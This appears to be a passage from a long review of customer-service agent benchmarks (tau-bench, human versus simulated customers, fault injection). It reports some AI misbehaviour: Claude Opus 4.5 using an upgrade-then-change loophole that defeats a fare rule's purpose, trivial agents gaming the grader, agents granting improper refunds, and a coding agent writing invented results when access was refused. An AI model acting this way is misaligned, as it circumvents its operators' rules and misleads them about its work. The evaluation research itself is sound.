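On the published tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 have the same score, exactly at the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated. On the corrected tasks, they are ten points apart. Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over the older Opus 4.1 shrinks to a half-point gap, which is meaningless because each of the 50 tasks is worth two points. A buyer who relied on the published scores would have seen no reason to pay more for Opus 4.5. Anthropic corrected a test that its own models then took, which is a reason for some caution, but Sierra credited both Amazon's audit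 and several of Anthropic's fixes when it announced τ³-bench.

The r_output half of the grade can also be faulty. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ² task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two flights remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. The answer key requires the string "1628", a total that includes the trips the customer asked to cancel. The run therefore fails, even though the database and every tool call are correct.

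Tests of this kind can be more reliable. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major faults and five minor ones in the 114 telecom tasks in τ².

### A loophole that helped the customer

Some disputed failures don't come from errors in the answer key. τ-bench's policy doesn't allow passengers to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. In some tasks the customer asks for such a change, and the answer key lists refusal as the correct response. Anthropic, which describes two workarounds, found that Claude Opus 4.5 often looked for another way to get the customer onto the flight.

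One was to cancel the ticket and book a new one, on the reasoning that this was not a "modification". The other was to upgrade the ticket first, because any passenger, including one in basic economy, may pay to move to a higher cabin, and passengers in higher cabins may change flights. Opus 4.5 then changed the flight and sometimes moved the passenger back down afterwards. It wrote in its reasoning that this "would be within policy". The grader marked these runs as failures.

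Cancelling and rebooking is less clearly wrong than the grade suggests. In Yao and colleagues' introductory example, the agent refuses to change a basic economy flight and proposes cancelling and rebooking instead. Whether that complies with the policy depends on the cancellation rules, which allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, for instance, or when the airline has cancelled the flight. The upgrade route satisfies each rule individually but defeats the restriction's apparent purpose, which is to make cheap tickets inflexible. An airline might well object to an agent that offered this route to every caller.

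A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish an agent that found an unforeseen route through the rules from one that never read them. Anthropic treats the use of such a route as a gap between the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and reports that the behaviour stopped when the policy stated that no way of changing the flight was acceptable. An airline could easily add such a statement. Anthropic also advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

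### Errors that raise the score

Errors in τ-bench's answer key make agents look worse than they are, but other features of the benchmark make them look better. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the correct result is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks, so it scores 38%, ahead of GPT-4o's original 35.2%. An agent that sends the customer the entire database scores 40%, because the grader finds the required text somewhere in the reply.

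On repeated runs, the models compare even worse with an agent that does nothing. That agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any k, while GPT-4o's pass^4 was 20.0% and the 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues examined averaged 20.8% at pass^5. Nobody would deploy the do-nothing agent, which fails every task that requires a booking, but its score shows that zero is the wrong baseline. A low score can come either from refusing everything or from granting too much. GPT-4o without the policy document scored 10.8%, presumably because it granted requests that it should have refused. Reporting results separately for tasks that call for a change and tasks that call for a refusal would remove most of this ambiguity.

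Cleaning the answer key may make this problem worse. Several of the deleted tasks had keys that wrongly required a cancellation or a payment, so an agent that does nothing fails them. Deleting them makes refusals a larger share of the test. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, the customer presses for something the policy forbids, so an agent that does nothing would probably pass many of them.

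The range of situations is also narrow. The tools are small programs that always return the same result for the same request and database. No fare changes between the search and the booking, no search silently omits half the flights, and no connection drops after payment. The customer's goal is fixed before the conversation starts. Yao and colleagues also tried to remove every ambiguity, so any unclear instruction that remains counts as a defect of the test, not as something the agent should handle. By design, τ-bench covers hardly any of the four ways in which real bookings depart from the script. A score of 90% would show that an agent can apply complicated rules when the systems work and the customer's wishes do not change.

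Agents score much lower on some of Sierra's own additions to the benchmark, where conditions are less favourable. In the airline section, the agent receives the whole policy at the start. In the τ³ bank, it has to search 698 internal documents for the relevant rule, and Sierra reports that the best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of tasks. Success rose only to about 40% when the right documents were supplied, so finding the rule was not the main obstacle. Agents also do worse in spoken conversation. Text agents that reason before answering completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed between 31% and 51% with clear audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. These results are for models from around the beginning of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

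Customers also vary, and some push for exceptions to the policy. Kirgis and colleagues took the 13 tasks in which the simulated user does this and had a language model identify the runs in which the agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in to the customer. The pass^5 score doesn't reflect this difference, even though improper exceptions cost the airline money.

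Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some agents with respectable scores would do far worse in service, where customers learn to argue. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show it. Customers argue in more than half of the tasks they kept, which is probably a larger share than at most service desks. GPT-4 Turbo might therefore do better at an airline with few such customers than it did in the test. A safer conclusion is that two agents with equal scores can perform very differently when the mixture of customers changes. *XYEval* (2026) tests agents with customers who suggest a wrong step, such as cancelling the reservation, but accept the agent's guidance if it objects. An agent that fails this test has agreed too readily rather than given in to pressure.

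### Reading the logs

People found the faulty keys, the loophole and the persuaded agents by reading records of the runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this should be a normal part of testing. They call it log analysis, the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did at each step and how the grader judged the result.

Some failures on the airline tasks cost more than others. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists errors found by an automated reading of the airline logs. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delay when the rules called for $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. In another run it bought a ticket with the wrong card and could not reverse the payment. Each counts as one failure, the same as a run in which the agent gave up and the customer lost nothing. An airline deciding whether to let an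 agent issue refunds needs to know whether costly or harmless failures are more common.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that designers should build better tests, which would make reading the logs unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find, and the history of τ-bench supports them. Its designers took unusual care, running every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspecting the ones it seldom or never passed. When they read 40 failed GPT-4o runs in the shop, they traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the instructions, which they corrected. The shop section still had a ceiling of about 92%. The objection and the reply are less opposed than they seem, because the designers improved the test by reading logs.

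Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. But a test is meant to predict later behaviour, and a success that depended on a quirk of the simulation may vanish when the scaffold or the booking system changes. Evaluators can find such a quirk only by reading the log. This argument is persuasive for an agent that passes by doing nothing. It is weaker for the upgrade loophole, which might work just as well at a real airline with the same rules. The airline could learn from the log what the agent did, but would still have to decide whether to allow it.

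The most practical objection is that the log readers can be wrong. People can't read thousands of long logs, so language models do most of the reading, and they make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting correctly over many steps, and that it costs less than running more tests. Their results partly support this. The researchers judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks faulty, of which GPT-5 found 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. But GPT-5 also flagged 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine. Models of that generation could narrow the search, but deleting every task they flagged would also have removed many sound ones.

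Companies may also resist publishing logs, which can expose customers' data, trade secrets or test answers. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. This is less of a problem for an airline testing an agent on its own service desk, because the airline already has the logs and knows which mistakes it can tolerate.

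## Real people in place of the simulated customer

τ-bench scores predict performance in service only if the simulated customer behaves roughly as real customers do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this by running the whole test with people.

The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read a task's customer instructions, played the customer in a chat window and ended the conversation when the matter seemed finished. Participants then answered a survey about what the agent had achieved and how the conversation had felt. Three people did each of the 165 original airline and shop tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested the same agent on the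 same tasks with 31 simulated customers: 27 general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, and four that their developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation.

The agent passed 63.6% of the time with real people as customers. It passed more often, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models in that role. Chance could shift the human figure by about four points either way, which is too little to explain a 14-point gap, but 77.8% is the highest of 31 results and the usual gap is smaller. The agent passed less often with the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' poor handling of complicated role-play instructions. One of these models, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the service agent.

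### Terse customers and talkative models

In one shop task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and an order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and wasn't sure when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same name and postcode in full sentences and explained that it didn't have the order number. It later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulated customer needed three turns, compared with eight for the human.

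The same differences appear across the whole set of conversations:

| Measure | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach, such as "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
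| Order numbers, email addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". An agent has little to work out when a customer supplies every detail at once, but it has to ask what is wrong when the customer replies only "No", and each extra question is another chance for a misunderstanding. Real people also complained more bluntly when a conversation went badly, whereas simulated customers tended to suggest something else politely.

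This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't vary one habit at a time. UserLM-8B gave nearly twice as many details per message as people did, and the agent still did worse with it. The counts of complaints and changes of approach also come from matching words in all messages, not only those that followed an agent's mistake.

Newer models may instead push back too often when they play the user. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real chatbot conversations and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back on 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. GPT-6 Luna pushed back on 27.1% of both, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 43.4% and 23.6%. Luna objected mainly when the chatbot was factually wrong, sometimes disputing a claim that its own character had made. These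 were general chats, not service calls, but the results suggest that testers can no longer assume a simulated customer is too agreeable.

### Different simulators, different customers

Changing only the simulated customer can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and varied the model that played the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the difference may be because the newer model was trained on the published tasks.

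The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. To choose these, they ran each candidate task five times with a simulated customer and picked three at every success rate from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants the agent passed 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close, but the gaps were larger for some groups of tasks. With people, it passed 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and only 39.0% on those it had passed 60% of the time.

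The gap on the hardest tasks is partly due to how those tasks were selected. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so some of the "0%" tasks probably had true success rates above zero. Chance in the selection doesn't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, but that figure is based on three tasks.

The agent's success also depended on who the customer was. It passed 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. When the customer was Black, the agent more often took the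 right kind of action but got a detail wrong. The researchers recruited participants by race and dialect together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Differences between young adults in the four countries were not statistically significant.

An airline that tested its agent only with a simulated customer would get one score and would not learn that the agent served some customers much worse than others. GPT-4o is an old model, so the gap may be smaller or larger with a current agent.

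### Mistakes by the customer

Customers cause some of the failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They held the customer alone responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) drew on 483 of the Carnegie Mellon conversations and found the opposite, attributing 21% of the failures to the customer when the customer was a person and 29% when it was GPT-5.4 Mini. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and Kantharuban and Mueller had a language model do most of the labelling, so it remains unclear whether people make more mistakes than simulators.

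Blame can be hard to assign even in a single conversation. Zhou and colleagues describe an airline task in which the agent opens the wrong reservation and the human customer curtly rejects it. But the customer had given the agent that reservation's code. Kantharuban and Mueller quote the same exchange and attribute the failure to the customer.

When Kantharuban and Mueller excluded failures caused by the customer or the test software, the agent's success rate rose from 61% to 75% with human customers and from 70% to 81% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer. The gap narrowed from nine points to six, which suggests that customers' mistakes explain only part of it.

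The 75% measures the agent's own competence more fairly, but the 61% is a better guide to the service travellers would get. Real travellers also give the wrong booking code, and an airline benefits if its agent notices the mistake.

### When the customer and the grader disagree

τ-bench's automatic grade and the customers' own verdicts often conflicted. People judged 70.6% of the runs marked as failures to be successes. They judged 33% of the runs marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. In numbers, that is about 127 of 180 failed runs and 104 of 315 passed ones, so customer and grader disagreed in nearly half of all the conversations. Customers reported success about as often after a failing grade as after a passing one.

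This result could have several causes. The end-state check fails an agent that books a slightly more expensive flight, even if the customer is happy to take it, and many of the airline tasks have faulty answer keys. Some of the conflict may also be only apparent. The survey let customers answer "No" because of a policy that the agent had clearly explained, and 81% of those runs had passed. In such a case, the customer didn't get what they requested, and the agent was right to refuse it.

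Customers also can't see everything the grader checks. Kantharuban and Mueller describe a shop customer who asked for blue earbuds at the same price or less. The agent offered one pair as if it were the only choice, and the customer accepted, unaware that other blue pairs qualified. In an airline task, the customer claimed the airline had cancelled the flight. The agent cancelled the booking and promised a $124 refund without checking the flight's status, although the booking didn't qualify. Either customer could reasonably call the conversation a success, but the refund was a loss to the airline.

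The mismatch doesn't justify replacing end-state checks with customer surveys, because a sound check shows whether the airline's records ended up as its rules require, which a customer can't judge. But it doesn't show whether the customer was satisfied. Customers' ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were nearly the same for passed and failed runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grade is unrelated to quality as customers perceive it. That may be too strong, because errors in the answer key would weaken the relationship even if correct grades tracked satisfaction well. Repeating the comparison on corrected tasks would help settle this.

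Asking a language model to fill in the survey doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale whose only answers were no, partially and yes. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for task completion.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulated customer resembles people:

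USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. Each is the average score for several habits. A habit's score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is its value in the simulator and H its value in people. For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages are short, against 29.0% of people's, so the score for that habit is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

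Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Greater general ability raised scores only within the GPT family. Among the Gemini models, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The average can mislead a tester who mainly wants a realistic success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded less like a customer than GPT-5.1 and had a lower index (60.3 against 73.5), but it predicted the agent's results better. Its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, compared with 0.172 for GPT-5.1.

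In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a separate group (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures detect a defective simulator. They planted ten faults, such as telling the simulated user to approve broken work or to favour one agent. The behavioural part of the Carnegie Mellon index detected none of them, and three rival sets of measures each detected five or six. The group's own measures detected all ten, but the group had also designed the faults. The test used sessions in which people built things such as web apps and games, so the index might do better on customer service.

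### Attempts to write a better customer

Zhou and colleagues tried to close the gap with a new prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, against 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The result shows that correcting several habits at once is difficult, but a test of one prompt on one small model doesn't rule out that prompting could work.

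Seshadri and colleagues made a simpler change, asking GPT-4o to limit its polite expressions. The simulation then matched Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants better, but white American and Nigerian participants worse. Because the groups differ, a single prompt is unlikely to suit them all.

With more elaborate methods, simulated customers can sound human and still distort the result. Kantharuban and Mueller tested PPol, which searches automatically for realistic customer personas. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, PPol did best on an automatic measure of human-like behaviour, but the agent's success rate fell to 27%, compared with 61% with people, and the simulated customer caused 88% of the failures. Their own method, which learns personas from real conversations, brought the success rate with Gemini closer to the rate with people but made no real difference with GPT-5.4 Mini.

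### People for a smaller sample

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how companies already use simulated customers to screen service agents before release. Real people are too slow and expensive to replace the simulators in every test. Zhou and colleagues propose using simulators to compare agents across a broad set of tasks, then repeating a smaller set with real people as the customers. The smaller set would cover every domain and a range of difficulty, and testers would report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions still hold.

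The Carnegie Mellon study couldn't test how well simulators rank agents, because people talked to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues ran five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found roughly the same order of realism, but they had no human conversations with that agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared nine agents in their building sessions. The simulator that ranked agents best put 30 of the 36 pairs in the same order as real users' reactions did. The simulator with the best overall score for realism and ranking combined got 26 pairs right. A simulator can therefore be useful for choosing between agents even if its success rates are wrong, but agents with similar scores need to be checked with people.

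The human benchmark's figure of 63.6% could be too high as an estimate for real service. Paid participants aren't booking trips of their own, and a real traveller might give up where a participant carries on to finish the job. The researchers also kept only conversations that passed an automatic quality check, which may have removed some of the confused or careless customers whom agents find hardest. An airline could avoid the problem by recruiting its own customers for the human sample.

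That sample also has to be large enough for its purpose. With 100 conversations and a success rate near 64%, the margin of error is about nine points either way. That is small enough to detect a simulator that inflates the score by 14 points, but too large to distinguish two similar agents. If their true success rates differ by five points, a tester needs roughly 1,400 conversations with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce that number.

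## Booking systems and tools that return errors

τ-bench's airline tools never time out or reject a fare that has changed. Real booking systems do both, and an agent needs a different response to each kind of error. Duffel, whose interface supplied the five-step booking procedure, publishes more than 70 error codes for flights and hotels. The main flight errors fall into five groups according to the right response:

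| Response | Error | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Too many requests | Wait until the reset time given in the reply, then repeat the call |
| Retry | Service unavailable | Repeat the call later, since no booking exists |
| Correct the request | Missing field, or a phone number in the wrong format | Fix the field and resubmit |
| Correct the request | Price changed | Fetch the offer again and submit the new total |
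| Search again | Offer expired or no longer available | Run a new search and choose from the new offers |
| Ask the traveller | Payment declined | Request another means of payment |
| Stop | Internal server error while creating an order | Do not repeat the order; contact support |

The right response to one error can be useless or expensive for another. Retrying an order never works if the offer has expired, and offers usually last only 15 to 30 minutes. After an internal server error, the airline may already have created the ticket, so retrying the order may buy a second one.

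When a fare has changed, Duffel advises resubmitting the booking with the new total. That suits a small difference, but the error code is the same whether the fare has risen by £2 or £200, so an agent needs a limit above which it asks the traveller.

### Errors that mislead

Some error messages have more than one possible cause. "Offer no longer available" usually means that the fare is gone, but airlines also send it when the passenger types in the search and the booking don't match, for instance when a passenger counts as a child in one but not the other. An agent that repeats the same search could keep getting the error. Duffel recommends giving each passenger's age in the search instead of a passenger type.

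Other error messages contain risky advice. If Duffel finds an existing booking with the same details, its error message suggests selecting another offer. An agent that follows this suggestion could buy a second flight for someone who already has one. It should check the existing booking first.

Duffel has made some errors more informative. A changed price used to produce the error "offer no longer available", so software had to start a new search. Duffel's *A new order creation error code* explains that a separate code now lets the software keep the flight and accept the new fare. It also warns that the fetched offer still shows the old price when an airline's pricing and booking systems are out of sync. An agent without a retry limit could get stuck there too.

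Another change distinguished failures that left no order from those that might have. Duffel used to return the same internal server error for every unexpected airline failure, because a request that times out can leave an order that Duffel doesn't know about. No model could tell from that error whether an order existed. Duffel's *We've added a new error code* introduced "order not created", which guarantees that the airline has made no order and taken no payment. An agent that receives it can look for another flight without risking a duplicate booking.

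Developers can test some of these cases in advance by triggering them deliberately, a method called fault injection. According to Duffel's *Test your integration*, a test search from Gatwick to Heathrow produces an offer that is no longer available, and one from Heathrow to Stansted produces a changed price.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's ReliabilityBench applies fault injection to agents more systematically. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database lists two flights, at 500 and 300, and an end-state check tests whether Bob has the cheaper one.

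A program sits between the agent and its tools and replaces some replies with faults. The faults include timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits, partial or empty replies, out-of-date data and schema drift, meaning that a tool's data format has changed. Gupta combines them with two other sources of difficulty in what the paper calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average over tasks of pass^k, with instructions reworded at level ε and faults injected at level λ

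At ε = 0.1, the instructions contain synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. At ε = 0.2, they also contain irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections. At λ = 0.2, about 15% to 20% of tool calls fail.

Rewording alone lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. With rewording and faults together, the rate was 84.0%.

Gupta also compared two scaffolds. ReAct cycles through reasoning, calling a tool and reading the result, while Reflexion adds a step in which the model criticises its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that reflection may make faults worse, but the samples are small. If the two scaffolds were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

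Other findings rest on even fewer runs. Gupta reports that rate limits lower success the most, with agents succeeding in 93.75% of runs under rate limits and 96.25% under a mixture of faults. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is between five failures and three. Gupta ran each combination of task and conditions only twice and tested only two old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

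The paper's boldest claim is that pass@1 overestimates reliability by 20% to 40%, so a developer whose agent scores 90% should expect 70% to 80% in production. Its results show smaller gaps. The success rate fell by 13 points from the best conditions to the worst. For ReAct's travel tasks, pass@1 was 87.5% and pass^2 was 75.0%, a gap of 12.5 points. Production may well be harsher than this test, but these experiments don't show an overestimate of 20% to 40%.

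### Faults taken from real reports

Gupta chose the mixture of faults by hand. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based theirs on failures that developers had reported. They studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. They collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source repositories and had GPT-4o classify each one by the failure's type and duration. Two researchers independently labelled 117 of the discussions and agreed closely with each other.

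Of the failures the researchers could use, 91.3% were permanent, meaning they recurred until somebody fixed them. Another 8.0% came and went, and 0.75% were brief. About 71% produced an explicit error message.

These are percentages of reports, not of failed calls. A developer is much more likely to report a tool that never works than one that times out once and then recovers. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and describe their mixture as a stress test.

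The researchers then gave 25 tasks to agents built on two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, each in three scaffolds. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions, for 1,350 runs in total. A language model graded the results out of 10. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because no agent can get data from a tool that never works.

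The paper's title says that scale "does not purchase fault tolerance". The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, and it finished fewer of the faulted runs (91.1% against 95.6%). But this is weak evidence about capability in general. The two models scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 on completed runs), so the larger one was at most slightly more capable on these tasks. The confidence interval was also wide enough to allow a modest advantage for either model.

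The choice of scaffold may have mattered more. Agents using LangChain, a popular framework, lost about 4.3 points under faults. Those using the other two scaffolds lost nearly a point more, though only one of these differences was statistically significant, and barely so. One of the two, a planner that often switched tools after a failure, encountered 8.6 faults per run, against 2.3 for LangChain. Some of its larger loss may therefore be due to making more tool calls rather than to how it handled each error.

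### Faults in the model's own replies

An agent depends on its model as well as its tools, and the model usually runs on another company's servers. AgentChaos, a 2026 testing tool, tampers with the model's replies before the scaffold receives them. Its 65 fault configurations include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, garbled text and replies cut to 30% of their length. A fault can occur once, on every call, at random or in a burst at the start.

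Its developers tested four multi-agent systems on programming and mathematics problems, and a fifth, single-agent system on software repairs. On one set of programming problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder lost an average of 48.6 points, while the other three multi-agent systems lost between 18.5 and 24.2. MapCoder is a pipeline in which each stage passes its work to the next, so a truncated plan can spoil all the later stages. A system that repeatedly runs and revises its work has more chances to detect the error.

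In the AgentChaos tests, MapCoder came last with all four models, by more than 24 points, but the order of the other systems changed. EvoMAC, for example, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. These figures contradict the AgentChaos website's statement that the ranking is identical with every model. They support the conclusion that MapCoder is fragile whichever of the four models it uses, which is narrower than the website's conclusion that architecture determines robustness, "not model capability".

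*MAS-FIRE* (2026) also found that in multi-agent systems, designs that loop back to check earlier work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse. Stronger models did not consistently make the systems more robust.

### How the error reaches the model

A scaffold can also change how the model responds by presenting the same error differently. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted errors by the correct next step, much as in the table above. The model should repeat the same request after a temporary outage, correct the request if the error names a bad value, and stop and tell the user if it is denied permission. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single correct response.

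Agents normally receive an error inside the tool's reply. When errors arrived this way, five of six models retried the call at most 37% of the time after a temporary error, although retrying was the correct response. When the scaffold moved the error into a note in the user's message, the same five models responded correctly almost every time, both to temporary errors and to errors that identified a bad value. Adding a sentence of guidance, such as "This is a temporary failure", also helped most models.

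The best way to deliver the note depended on the model. When the scaffold deleted the failed call from the conversation and left only the note, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after an unrecoverable error 2% of the time, compared with 95% when it received the original error. When the scaffold kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, the model stopped every time.

Woo and colleagues built this second version into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a separate test with injected faults, it raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. On another fault test it made no measurable difference. The software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the right guidance for 29.8% of errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. An agent program that was given the exact kind of fault scored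 another 17 to 19 points, even though it put its guidance in the tool's reply, which was usually the weaker position. Developers therefore have good reason to pass on precise codes such as "order not created" rather than only a general failure message.

The guidance also reduced fabrication in a small test where a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the guidance, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in five.

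### Why the studies disagree

ReAct recovered from most of Gupta's faults, while the agents in the MCP study lost 60% of their score. One reason is that a retry could fix many of Gupta's faults, whereas only nine of the 1,905 faults injected in the MCP study were brief or intermittent. If calls fail at random 17.5% of the time, the rate in Gupta's medium setting, three attempts in a row all fail only about 0.5% of the time, but retrying a permanently broken tool never works. The two studies mostly tested different skills, so their results don't contradict each other.

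Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated these conditions in *When Tools Fail* by building ToolMaze, a test with 400 tasks. Some tasks can be completed with only one sequence of tools, but others let the agent switch to a substitute tool or a different sequence. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a permanent one lasts for the whole run. If a fault is permanent and no other route exists, the agent should stop, and stopping counts as a success. Every model faced the same faults twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that warned about failures.

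| Model and prompt | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with warning | 68.0% | 71.3% | 46.8% |

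A researcher who tested only temporary errors with the warning would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles faults almost perfectly. With permanent errors and no warning, the same model would appear to lose about two thirds of its ability. The warning nearly eliminated the loss from temporary errors, which suggests that the model could recover but often didn't try. It helped less with permanent errors, where the agent has to find another route or recognise that none exists. (Faults without an error message did more damage still, cutting Claude's success to about 6% with the ordinary prompt.)

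How much the model matters also depends on which layer fails. When a tool returns an error, the model processes it and selects the next action. In *AgentCheck* (2026), a Gemini agent handled all 40 faults in running tools, while a Llama agent handled 26. But when the model's reply arrives truncated, as in AgentChaos, the model cannot repair it unless the scaffold detects the problem or passes the work back. The emphasis on system design in the AgentChaos results is therefore unsurprising.

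Stronger models seem to handle errors better, but Zhu and colleagues found that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did. They tested models that were current in mid-2026, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

### What a fault-injection test can show

A test may inject a fault correctly and still not support its designers' conclusion. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *SSCBench*, using 1,191 faulted runs on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. In one kind of fault, the airline's tool confirms a flight change but leaves the reservation as it was. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has been changed, a tester can conclude that it ignored contrary evidence only if it had already seen the unchanged reservation.

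In the main analysis of this fault, agents accepted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those, the agent never saw the real reservation. In another 27, it saw the reservation only after acting on the false information or repeating it to the customer. The agent could have disregarded evidence it already had in only the remaining 17. The 101 runs are evidence that agents spread false confirmations, which is a different problem from disregarding evidence and needs a different remedy. Agents that never check the reservation need a rule that makes them check, but that rule is not enough for an agent that disregards the result, which needs to use what it finds.

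Some models also checked more often than others. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation before relying on it in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30. How careful the agents appeared also depended on the test's design. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, agents reread it in 18 of 115 runs instead of 61, and accepted the false confirmation in all 115 instead of 76.

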